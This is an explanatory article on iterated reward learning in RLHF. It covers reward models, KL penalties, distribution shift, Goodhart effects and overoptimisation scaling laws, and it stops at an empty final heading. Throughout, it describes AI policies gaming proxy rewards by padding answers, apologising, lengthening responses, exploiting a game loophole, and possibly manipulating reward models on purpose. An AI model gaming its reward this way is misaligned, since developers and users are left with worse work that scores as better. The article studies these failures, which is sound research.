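# Learning rewards from a model's own outputs: distribution shift and reward hacking in iterated preference learning

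## How does a model learn a reward from judgements of its own behaviour?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rules of a board game supply the score, but nobody knows how to write a rule that scores how helpful an answer to a medical question is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of the program's behaviour, a second program learns to predict which example they will prefer, and its predictions are used as the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots.

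Learning a reward from judgements is attractive because people can often evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that this holds for many tasks. For example, someone who could never write a good sonnet may still pick the better of two.

Developers usually repeat this process. After training changes the model's behaviour, they collect judgements of the new behaviour, refit the reward model and train again. In this loop, called iterated reward learning, the model being trained produces the examples used to fit its own reward model. If the reward model contains a mistake, training pushes the model towards behaviour that exploits it, and the next judgements cover the resulting behaviour. Refitting on those judgements may correct the mistake, leave it in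 place or entrench it.

### From comparisons to scores

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest example. The thermostat reads the room temperature, can turn the heater on or off, and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. One policy it might learn is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A trajectory is a complete run of its behaviour, such as one night of switching the heater on and off.

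With a chatbot, the policy is the language model. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and each complete response is one trajectory. Lambert explains that the usual set-up is simpler than the thermostat's because the response does not affect which prompt comes next, and the whole response receives one score rather than a score for each word.

The reward model, which supplies the score, is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, R(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Developers commonly collect judgements by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, because people find it hard to score quality directly and do so inconsistently.

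To get from verdicts to numbers, developers assume that each response has a hidden strength and that verdicts reflect the strengths noisily. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge picks a. A gap of three points gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the verdicts people actually gave as likely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual verdict. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked a and 1.31 if the judge picked b, so less expected verdicts lead to larger adjustments in the scores.

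Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Comparisons also lose information about how much better one response is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Evaluators always recognise actions of type A as worth 1. They recognise actions of type B as worth 10 on 40% of occasions, and otherwise overlook the value and count it as 0. B's average rating is 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit scores A about 0.4 higher. Judges also sometimes disagree with each other. Agreement rates range from 63% to 77% in the three RLHF projects whose figures Casper and colleagues collect.

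So even a well-fitted reward model produces only a proxy reward. The true reward is the behaviour's actual value to the people concerned, and nobody observes it directly.

### What the policy maximises

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to score well, but they also charge it for straying. The standard objective is:

expected R(x, y) − β × KL divergence of π from π_ref

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π writes. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The starting model already writes fluent text, but Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models trained this way often end up writing nonsense.

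This objective has a known best solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign leaves a quantity to minimise: the average of log(π/π_ref) − R/β. Moving R/β inside the logarithm and normalising by Z(x) turns this into the KL divergence between π and the distribution above, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is that distribution.

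The optimal policy weights each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential of its score. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response once in a thousand times, and the reward model scores it 5 and everything else 1. Whether or not the response deserves its 5, the optimal policy produces it about 5% of the time with β = 1, 75% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.25.

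Real training only approximates this solution, and sometimes the penalty is so weak that the solution is a poor guide to the result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets β to 0.0001. With β that small, the optimum puts practically all probability on the top-scoring response, so how far a policy moves presumably depends more on the length of training than on the penalty. Lambert reports that many recent reasoning models are trained without this penalty, with long training runs and a reward that is harder to over-exploit.

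In repeated training, the reference can be a fixed starting model or the policy from the previous round, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. If the reward model barely changes, k rounds with the reference updated each round lead to the same policy as a single round with β divided by k. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that each step stays small, but the steps add up until the estimated reward dominates.

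### One round, then another

Wolf and colleagues write the whole loop out as an algorithm. Applied to an imaginary assistant that answers household questions, its first round goes like this:

1. The starting policy π₀, a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers, writes two answers to each of 1,000 questions.
2. A judge marks the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model, R₁, to the 1,000 verdicts.
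4. They freeze R₁ and train the policy against it. The policy writes new answers, R₁ scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, less the KL penalty. The result is π₁.

No judge takes part in step 4, which may involve far more answers than anyone compared. Suppose the longer answer usually won in step 2 because it was usually more complete. The verdicts alone don't determine whether R₁ learns to reward completeness or length, since either could fit them. If R₁ rewards length, π₁ will write long answers, some of them padded.

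The second round repeats these steps, except that π₁ writes the pairs. Most pairs now contain two long answers, and a judge who dislikes padding can show this in the labels, perhaps for the first time. Developers fit R₂ to the new labels, with or without the old ones, and train π₂ against it, starting from π₀ or π₁.

At this point, the policy's own outputs become training data for the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues define the error that the reward model is trained to minimise as an average over responses drawn from the current policy. The more often the policy writes an answer, the more a mistake about that answer adds to the error, and mistakes about answers it never writes add nothing.

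Developers accept this dependence because the starting policy writes mostly mediocre answers, so R₁ is trained on few excellent ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that it can then become miscalibrated at higher rewards. To collect judgements of better answers, developers need a policy that writes them. According to Lambert, leading models now go through many rounds of training.

### Who does the judging

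The loop above leaves the judge unspecified, and a great deal depends on who or what fills the role.

In the original form, people judge the outputs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful one or, when the task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The team updated its reward models and policies roughly every week and had the workers talk to the new policies. Each round adds new information about what people prefer, but takes considerable money and time.

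A model can judge outputs in place of a person. Lambert notes that a strong language model picked the winners in most of the popular datasets for the simpler methods, which fit a policy directly to comparisons. The judge may be a separate system or, in self-rewarding training, the policy itself. To study the loop under controlled conditions, researchers also replace human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which lets them measure a stand-in for true reward. Filtering also relies on a model's judgements, though no person compares answers. *SIRI* (2025) describes a line of work in which a model writes answers, a reward model labels them, and developers fine-tune the model on the result.

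A model can also learn a reward without a judge, by treating its outputs as demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Normally the behaviour is a person's, and the inference relies on people acting on what they want. If the behaviour is the policy's own, the trajectory is a self-generated demonstration, which counts as evidence of what is wanted merely because the policy produced it.

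Some methods without a judge work differently. In SPIN, a training method that *SIRI* contrasts with reward-model labelling, the winner of every comparison is a fixed human-written response, and the loser is the model's own response. The information comes from the human text, and the model's outputs serve only as examples to move away from.

### Distribution shift, reward hacking and a dilemma

A learned model is usually reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the outputs used to fit a reward model and the outputs it must now score. In most of machine learning, such a shift comes from changes in the world. Here training causes it, because R₁ learned from π₀'s answers and step 4 is meant to produce a policy that answers differently.

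Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward but fails to raise the true reward, or lowers it. For example, Xiong and colleagues note that a policy that maximises a reward for safety tends to avoid giving answers at all. Reward hacking and distribution shift can occur together, but each can also occur alone. A policy can shift to new kinds of answer that the reward model happens to score correctly, which does no damage. It can also hack the reward without any shift, by exploiting a mistake that was in the data from the start because the judges approved of something that was not in their interest.

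Casper and colleagues describe a dilemma in training a reward model and a policy together. If developers fit the reward model in advance to a fixed dataset, it is likely to be wrong about the very outputs that the policy will later produce. If they fit it to the policy's own outputs, they risk what Casper and colleagues call "auto-induced distributional shift", in which features that the reward model overrates become steadily more common in the feedback data and features that it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and they are hard to correct through feedback once the policy has stopped producing varied alternatives.

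Overrating a feature is easier to correct in the next round than underrating it. If R₁ overrates padding, the next batch of answers will contain more of it, so a judge who can recognise padding gets many chances to mark it down. An underrated feature can become too rare for judges to correct the error. Suppose that a tenth of π₀'s answers are short and blunt, that people like them as much as the others, and that R₁ mistakenly scores them three points lower. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy cuts their odds by a factor of about 400. The expected number of blunt answers among the second round's 2,000 falls from 200 to about one half, so R₂ gets little or no new evidence that R₁ was wrong.

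Casper and colleagues point out that collecting fresh labels too soon wastes information in the existing ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that feedback on a policy's behaviour is also limited because it is reactive, since people can object to a loophole only after the policy has found it.

Casper and colleagues nonetheless class the problems of joint training as "tractable", meaning that better methods within RLHF could address them. They call problems "fundamental" if solving them would require something other than RLHF, and they include reward hacking against an imperfect proxy in this category. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. It is least clear here, because a loop that repeatedly refits an imperfect proxy to the policy's outputs has both kinds of problem.

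## What can a model's own demonstrations reveal about human intent?

Judgements cost money, while a policy can produce behaviour for almost no money. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from demonstrations without a judge, so it seems like a cheaper alternative. For example, if a driver knows two routes home and takes the slower one past the park every evening, the habit suggests that the driver values the park more than the lost time.

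Behaviour alone never determines the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes both routes equally good, so it is also consistent with the driver's habit. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) shows that less trivial rewards can also mislead, because a reward can correctly identify the best policy and still give a terrible policy the same score as a decent one. Learners therefore need an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. A common assumption, known as maximum entropy, is that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. For a language model with a reference policy, this gives the same formula as the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The learner then looks for the reward R that makes the demonstrations most probable.

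When a person demonstrates, R stands for what that person wants. An optimised policy should fit the formula better than a person does, because developers trained it on exactly that objective, but R then stands for the proxy reward.

### Why the old proxy comes back

Suppose developers train π₀ against the reward model R₁ and reach the best solution of the objective, so that π₁ = π₀ × exp(R₁/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

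β log(π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) = R₁(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The left side contains only the two policies. The right side is the old proxy reward, R₁, minus a number that is the same for every response to a given prompt and so affects neither comparisons nor training. A learner that sees enough of π₁'s responses and uses π₀ as the reference therefore recovers R₁. If R₁ is the true reward plus an error, the learner recovers their sum and cannot separate the two using the demonstrations.

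In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models and derive a formula for the training step that leads to the same conclusion. Each step is the difference between a quantity's average over the demonstrations and its average over the model's own samples. If the demonstrations are also the model's own samples, the two averages are equal and the model does not change.

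Recovering R₁ exactly requires training to reach the optimum. The learner must also know π₀ and β, and have enough responses and a flexible enough reward model to estimate the ratio of probabilities. Real training meets none of these conditions perfectly. The conclusion about people requires much weaker assumptions. Training produces π₁ from π₀, R₁, a set of prompts and some random numbers. Human preferences can affect π₁ only through these inputs, so its outputs can't contain a human judgement that was in none of them. The outputs may still put existing information into a more usable form, which matters for one of the methods below.

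In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this experiment. They started from the language model Llama-2-7B and used five known reward models as targets. A new reward network was given only responses from the model before and after training, and learned to pick out the one response from the trained model among four from the original. Its scores ranked responses much as the target reward model did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs.

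The recovered rewards also contained flaws. In a setting where training had made answers needlessly long, Beigi and colleagues found 22 features in the recovered reward that corresponded to wordiness, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. This makes the technique useful for auditing a model whose reward hasn't been published. But to identify which features were flaws, they needed responses already known to be hacked, typically 100 to 500 of them. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), which also extracts rewards from models trained with RLHF, reports that the recovered reward is not unique, which is an older difficulty.

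### How a small bias grows

A hypothetical example shows what happens if developers repeat the procedure. Two responses, A and B, are equally good, and π₀ generates each half the time. R₁ mistakenly scores A higher by β ln 2. Assume that every round of training reaches the exact optimum, the learner recovers the reward perfectly from the latest policy's outputs, developers collect no new labels, and each round uses the previous policy as its reference.

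The exponential of ln 2 is 2, so each round doubles the odds of A:

| Policy | Odds of A to B | Share of A | Advantage of A in the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | – |
| π₁ | 2 : 1 | 2/3 | β ln 2 |
| π₂ | 4 : 1 | 4/5 | β ln 2 |
| π₃ | 8 : 1 | 8/9 | β ln 2 |

After ten rounds, A's share is 99.9%, although nobody preferred it. The learned reward is a fixed point, meaning that the procedure returns the same reward it was given. The policy keeps changing because each round applies that reward again from a new starting point.

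Refitting the reward model doesn't change the results here, since developers who kept R₁ and updated the reference would get the same numbers. But because each round fits a new reward model to new data, a developer might mistake its agreement with the old model for confirmation.

The result depends on the reference policy. If developers use π₀ as the reference for both inference and training, the policy settles at 2/3. If they infer the reward relative to π₀ but start each round of training from the latest policy, they count the earlier shift twice, and the odds grow from 2 to 4, 16 and 256.

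### Rankings from added noise

Some methods learn something useful from a policy's own rollouts by adding an assumption or data from elsewhere. Brown and colleagues' D-REX assumes that adding random actions makes behaviour worse. It first trains a network to imitate a handful of demonstrations, then runs the network at several noise levels, replacing some of its actions with random ones. D-REX ranks any run with less noise above any run with more, fits a reward model to these rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains a new policy on that reward model.

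The rankings help because noise destroys some features of behaviour faster than others. Features that fade as noise rises probably contribute to success, while those that are equally common at every noise level are probably irrelevant. The reward model can then extrapolate this trend to behaviour better than the best demonstration.

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. For each game, they used ten demonstrations and generated 20 runs at each of five noise levels. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, where the policy averaged −9.5 points compared with 14 for the best demonstration. In Beam Rider, the policy averaged 7,220 points compared with 2,216. In Q*bert, it reached 22,544 points compared with 850 by exploiting a known loophole in the game, so part of the success came from hacking the score used as the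 true reward.

Brown and colleagues took these demonstrations from programs they had partly trained on the real game score, so the demonstrators were mediocre but had learned from the true reward. If a policy has instead learned to exploit a reward model by padding its answers, random words will disrupt the padding along with everything else, and ranking the answers by noise would probably make padding look like a feature of good answers. Adding noise shows how the policy differs from random behaviour, and part of that difference may be the hack.

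### Outside text as the winner

SPIN brings in outside information more directly. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already learned to imitate a set of example responses. In each round the current model answers the same prompts, and training raises the probability of the example response relative to the model's own. With the standard loss, the ideal update is:

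new probability ∝ old probability × (target probability / old probability)^(1/λ)

Here the target is the distribution that the example responses come from, and λ controls the size of the step. The update makes a response more likely if its probability is lower under the model than under the target, and less likely if it is higher. The model stops changing when it matches the target. If developers used the model's own outputs as the target, the ratio would be one and the update would change nothing.

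Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model using 50,000 prompts. Its average score on six public benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains approached zero, as one would expect from a method with a fixed target. Although the paper describes the target as human data, the dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo models. The outside information therefore came from stronger chatbots, including whatever they had learned from people.

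Li and colleagues showed that SPIN is a special case of their inverse-reinforcement method. Their version, which generated new responses more often, raised the average on the same benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, but their own run of SPIN reached 61.02. In a more informative test, they trained a smaller model only on the responses that people had preferred in a set of comparisons, then measured the probability it assigned to the rejected ones. Ordinary imitation left the rejected responses more probable than the preferred ones. The inverse-reinforcement methods reversed this without using any rejected responses in training, apparently because the model's own outputs were a reasonable substitute.

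Unlike SPIN, the method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate reward model, labelling each demonstration as better than the current policy's response to the same prompt. It then trains the policy against that reward model and repeats the process. In a summarisation experiment, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against a much larger model from 24% to 33%, with GPT-4o as judge. The 10,000 demonstrations were summaries written by the larger model, which other developers had trained with RLHF on human comparisons, so human preferences still influenced the training indirectly.

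On a dialogue dataset, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, rose from 55.9% to 69.8% over two rounds, but its accuracy on the safety pairs fell from 62% to 49%. This kind of reward model learns whatever distinguishes the demonstrations from the model's own writing, which in ordinary dialogues may have little to do with safety. A good target evidently doesn't guarantee stable training either. In the same experiments, SPIN raised the starting model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round, but the score dropped to 3.29 in the second. The method with a separate reward model reached 6.60.

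### When the demonstrator is worse

All these methods assume that the outside example is better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested a version of this assumption in nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert human player, then learned from comparisons of short clips. Most of these comparisons came from a program that consulted the true score. In one condition, the researchers also paired each of the agent's earliest clips with a random clip from the human recordings and automatically labelled the human clip as better. This increased the initial batch from 500 comparisons to 1,500 without requiring any more judgements.

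The automatic labels improved performance in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. They made no significant difference in most other games, but they reduced performance in Breakout. The human player averaged only 38 points there and never tunnelled through the wall of bricks to let the ball bounce behind it, which is the best strategy in the game. The labels therefore favoured a style of play that a good agent should abandon.

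Ibarz and colleagues applied the automatic labels only to the agent's initial clips and kept collecting comparisons of its later behaviour throughout training. These comparisons mattered because an automatic label that is true at first can become false as the agent overtakes the human. They also mattered for reward hacking, since agents in the same study exploited reward models once the researchers stopped updating them.

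### Mutual-Taught: new outputs over old ones

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) poses the most serious challenge to the derivation because its method seems to do what the derivation rules out. The method updates a reward model using only the policy's outputs, without new human labels, and both models improve.

Shi and colleagues start with an eight-billion-parameter chat model (the policy) and an existing reward model of the same size, and divide about 60,000 prompts into three parts. On the first part, the policy writes five responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the resulting winners and losers. On the second part, the old and new policies each write one response to each prompt, and the new policy's response counts as the winner without any person or model comparing the two. The reward model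 trains on these pairs, and the updated reward model guides another round of policy training on the third part.

The labels in the second step contain the same information as demonstrations by the new policy. In the earlier example of two equally good responses, A's share is 1/2 under the old policy and 2/3 under the new one. Among 600 prompts, we expect 200 pairs in which the new policy wrote A and the old one wrote B, and 100 pairs the other way round. In the remaining 300 pairs, both responses are of the same kind, so A "beats" B in two thirds of the pairs that differ. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives A an advantage of ln 2, which is the old proxy's advantage divided by β. In general, the best fit to such pairs is log(π₁/π₀) plus a constant, the same quantity as in the derivation.

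In practice, Mutual-Taught departs from this ideal in several ways. Before using the pairs, Shi and colleagues discard those in which the old reward model scores the new response lower by more than a set margin. This removes some mistakes, but the filter identifies them from the old reward model's scores. In the two-response example, if each response always received the same score, the filter would discard exactly the 100 pairs in which B won.

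Other departures do add new information. The winner for policy training is the shortest response with an above-average score, a rule the researchers added to stop answers from growing longer. This rule encodes a human view about length that the reward model may lack. The researchers also mix in comparisons labelled by the original reward model and start each new reward model from the original one, which ties it to the preference judgements behind that model. Meta, the policy's developer, had already trained the policy extensively, so its responses can contain knowledge that the reward model never had.

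AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and adjusts for length. On this benchmark, the policy's reported win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of similar training with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, so updating the reward model seems to add about seven points. The updated reward model also helped train a different policy, which reached a win rate of 46.8% instead of 42.0%.

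The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0, and almost all of the gain was in reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 95.7. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the policy's stronger starting ability in reasoning, which fits the idea that the reward model gained from abilities the policy already had. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons of the first policy's outputs, labelled by the original reward model, the policy's AlpacaEval result fell by 6.3 points. But when they kept the pairs of old and new responses and used the original reward model to label the winner, results changed by less than one point. The choice of responses to compare therefore appears to matter more than always labelling the new one as the winner.

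The gains don't contradict the derivation, because a reward model can become more accurate on the current policy's outputs by making better use of information that it or the policy already had. The derivation rules out learning something about people that was in neither of them. Testing that would require planting a known error in the first reward model and checking whether the pairs remove it, which Shi and colleagues didn't do. They also measured quality mainly with GPT-4, which would miss any error it shares with the reward model.

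### Negative and positive examples

Whether a model's outputs are safe to learn from depends largely on whether training treats them as preferred or rejected. Suppose the policy has drifted to writing A two thirds of the time, while the outside text contains A and B equally often. If the model's outputs are the rejected side and λ = 2, ideal SPIN updates reduce A's share to 59% and then 54%, because the excess of A gives training more examples of A to push down. If the outputs are used as positive demonstrations, A's share rises to 80% and then 89%, because the same excess counts as evidence that A is good.

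Negative examples also have a drawback because they pull the policy towards the outside text even when that text is no better, which is what went wrong in Breakout. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits performance. The examples can't show that a policy has surpassed them, so someone has to notice and say so.

Mutual-Taught uses self-generated responses on both sides of each new pair, so it has no outside text to show when to stop. Instead, training ends when the new policy wins fewer than 60% of comparisons with its predecessor, as scored by the current reward model. In a four-round test, AlpacaEval results rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and 44.9%, then fell to 40.3%, and the rule detected the drop. It worked because the policy's gains on the reward model had also slowed. A policy that had found a flaw to exploit in the reward model would keep winning those comparisons, and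 the rule would let training continue.

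## Why does optimising a reward model expose its errors?

A reward model can score almost every response correctly and still give its top score to a bad one. Training a policy against it is effectively a search for high scores, so training tends to find such responses even when they are rare. Selecting high-scoring responses favours those that the reward model overrates, and training also moves the policy towards kinds of response that were missing from the reward model's data. Selection does harm even without this distribution shift, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

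### Choosing the highest score

Suppose we sample 1,000 responses to a prompt from a policy and keep the one that a reward model scores highest (best-of-n sampling). Each response's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is that value plus an independent error from the same distribution, so the errors average zero.

The score is the sum of the true value and the error, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score. The selected response is therefore still good, with an average true value of about 2.3, but its score is twice that. Selecting with a perfect reward model would give an average true value of 3.24.

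Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions: the share of the winning score that is real equals the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the score. Applied to the best of 1,000, it gives:

| Standard deviation of the error | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
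| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The least accurate reward model produces the highest score and the worst response, so a high proxy reward is poor evidence of success. More sampling still helps in this example. The true value of the selected response falls short of its score but never declines as the number of samples grows. With a million samples and an error standard deviation of 1, the winning score rises to about 6.9 and the true value to about 3.4.

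### When large errors are less rare

That reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose that one response in 100 triggers a glitch that adds 20 points to its score. The winner is now almost certainly one of the ten or so glitched responses. Its average true value drops to about 1.1 because it is the best of about ten responses instead of 1,000. Sampling more responses would slowly raise that value again, since there would be more glitched responses to choose from. But if there is always a rarer and larger glitch to find, sampling more mostly finds bigger errors.

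In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so when a sum of draws is very large, a single extreme term is usually responsible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if true value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the responses that reach a required score falls back to the average of all responses as that score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected responses instead rises without limit.

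Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The strong form can arise when a reward model's errors are not independent of true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which the largest errors fall on the responses with the lowest true value, so selecting for the score drives true value towards its minimum.

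Even errors with light tails can do damage if they depend on a response's true quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its scores for middling ones are noisy. Although the noise averages to zero, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses, and stronger selection never reaches the best ones.

### Responses the reward model never saw

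Experimenters usually see true value rise at first and then fall as they optimise the reward model harder. Heavy-tailed errors can produce this pattern without any distribution shift, because harder selection eventually picks out large errors instead of good responses. The pattern can't occur if true value and error are jointly normal, because true value then changes linearly with the score on average, so a proxy that helps at first keeps helping.

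Distribution shift can make true value rise and then fall even if the reward model makes no errors on its training data. Suppose an empty answer is worth zero, and an answer gains one point per 100 words up to 300 words and loses one point per 100 words after that. All the training answers are shorter than 300 words, so a reward model that learns "one point per 100 words" scores them all correctly. If a policy then learns to write 600-word answers, their proxy reward is 6 but their true value is zero.

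*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires a proxy reward to correlate with true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, and calls the proxy hackable if optimising it produces less true reward than the base policy earned. In one example, a few autonomous cars in a traffic simulation are meant to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After the cars are trained to increase average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes get longer.

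*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that when language models were trained on legal reasoning, proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while true reward stayed near zero. Optimising the proxy lengthened responses by 87 words on average, and many reached the maximum length allowed.

Reward hacking doesn't always need new kinds of response, because a reward model can also be wrong about ordinary ones, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can exploit this just by apologising more often.

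### Gao and colleagues' measurements

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall systematically with models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. They used a gold reward model with six billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

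The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one formula to each method of optimisation:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. In both formulas, a determines the initial gain, and b determines how soon and how steeply gold reward declines. With best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it declines more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

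Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted well, so the formulas describe the curves without explaining them. However, the researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

As reward models grew larger, *b* fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more data improved the gold score. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data made no difference.

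A larger policy didn't overoptimise faster. The six-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes, and they warned that policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model might not follow these curves.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to selection of noise, which lowers the initial gain, and most of the decline to responses unlike the reward model's training data. This fits the arithmetic above, but the experiment didn't separate the two effects. It also uses the gold reward model as the standard of truth, so it can't show what happens when the judges' own labels differ from what people want.

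### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the general shape of the curve has better support than the exact formula.

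Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, along with an explanation for the early part of the curve. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, as in the selection example, and prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed:

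σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9, so with plenty of data the limit is 3.4σ, slightly above the 3.24σ achieved with a perfect reward model.

The limit grows slowly with M. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and gives no information about the value of any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M. The maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Ignoring p, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise the limit by only about 40%.

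Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, found the n at which best-of-n sampling reached its highest gold score. When labels were noiseless, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this n, while a straight line in M explained at most 57%. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm.

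The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller divergence gives up possible gains, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. The proof assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their rewards, so it doesn't cover a loop that collects new comparisons from each improved policy.

### Why a low average error is not enough

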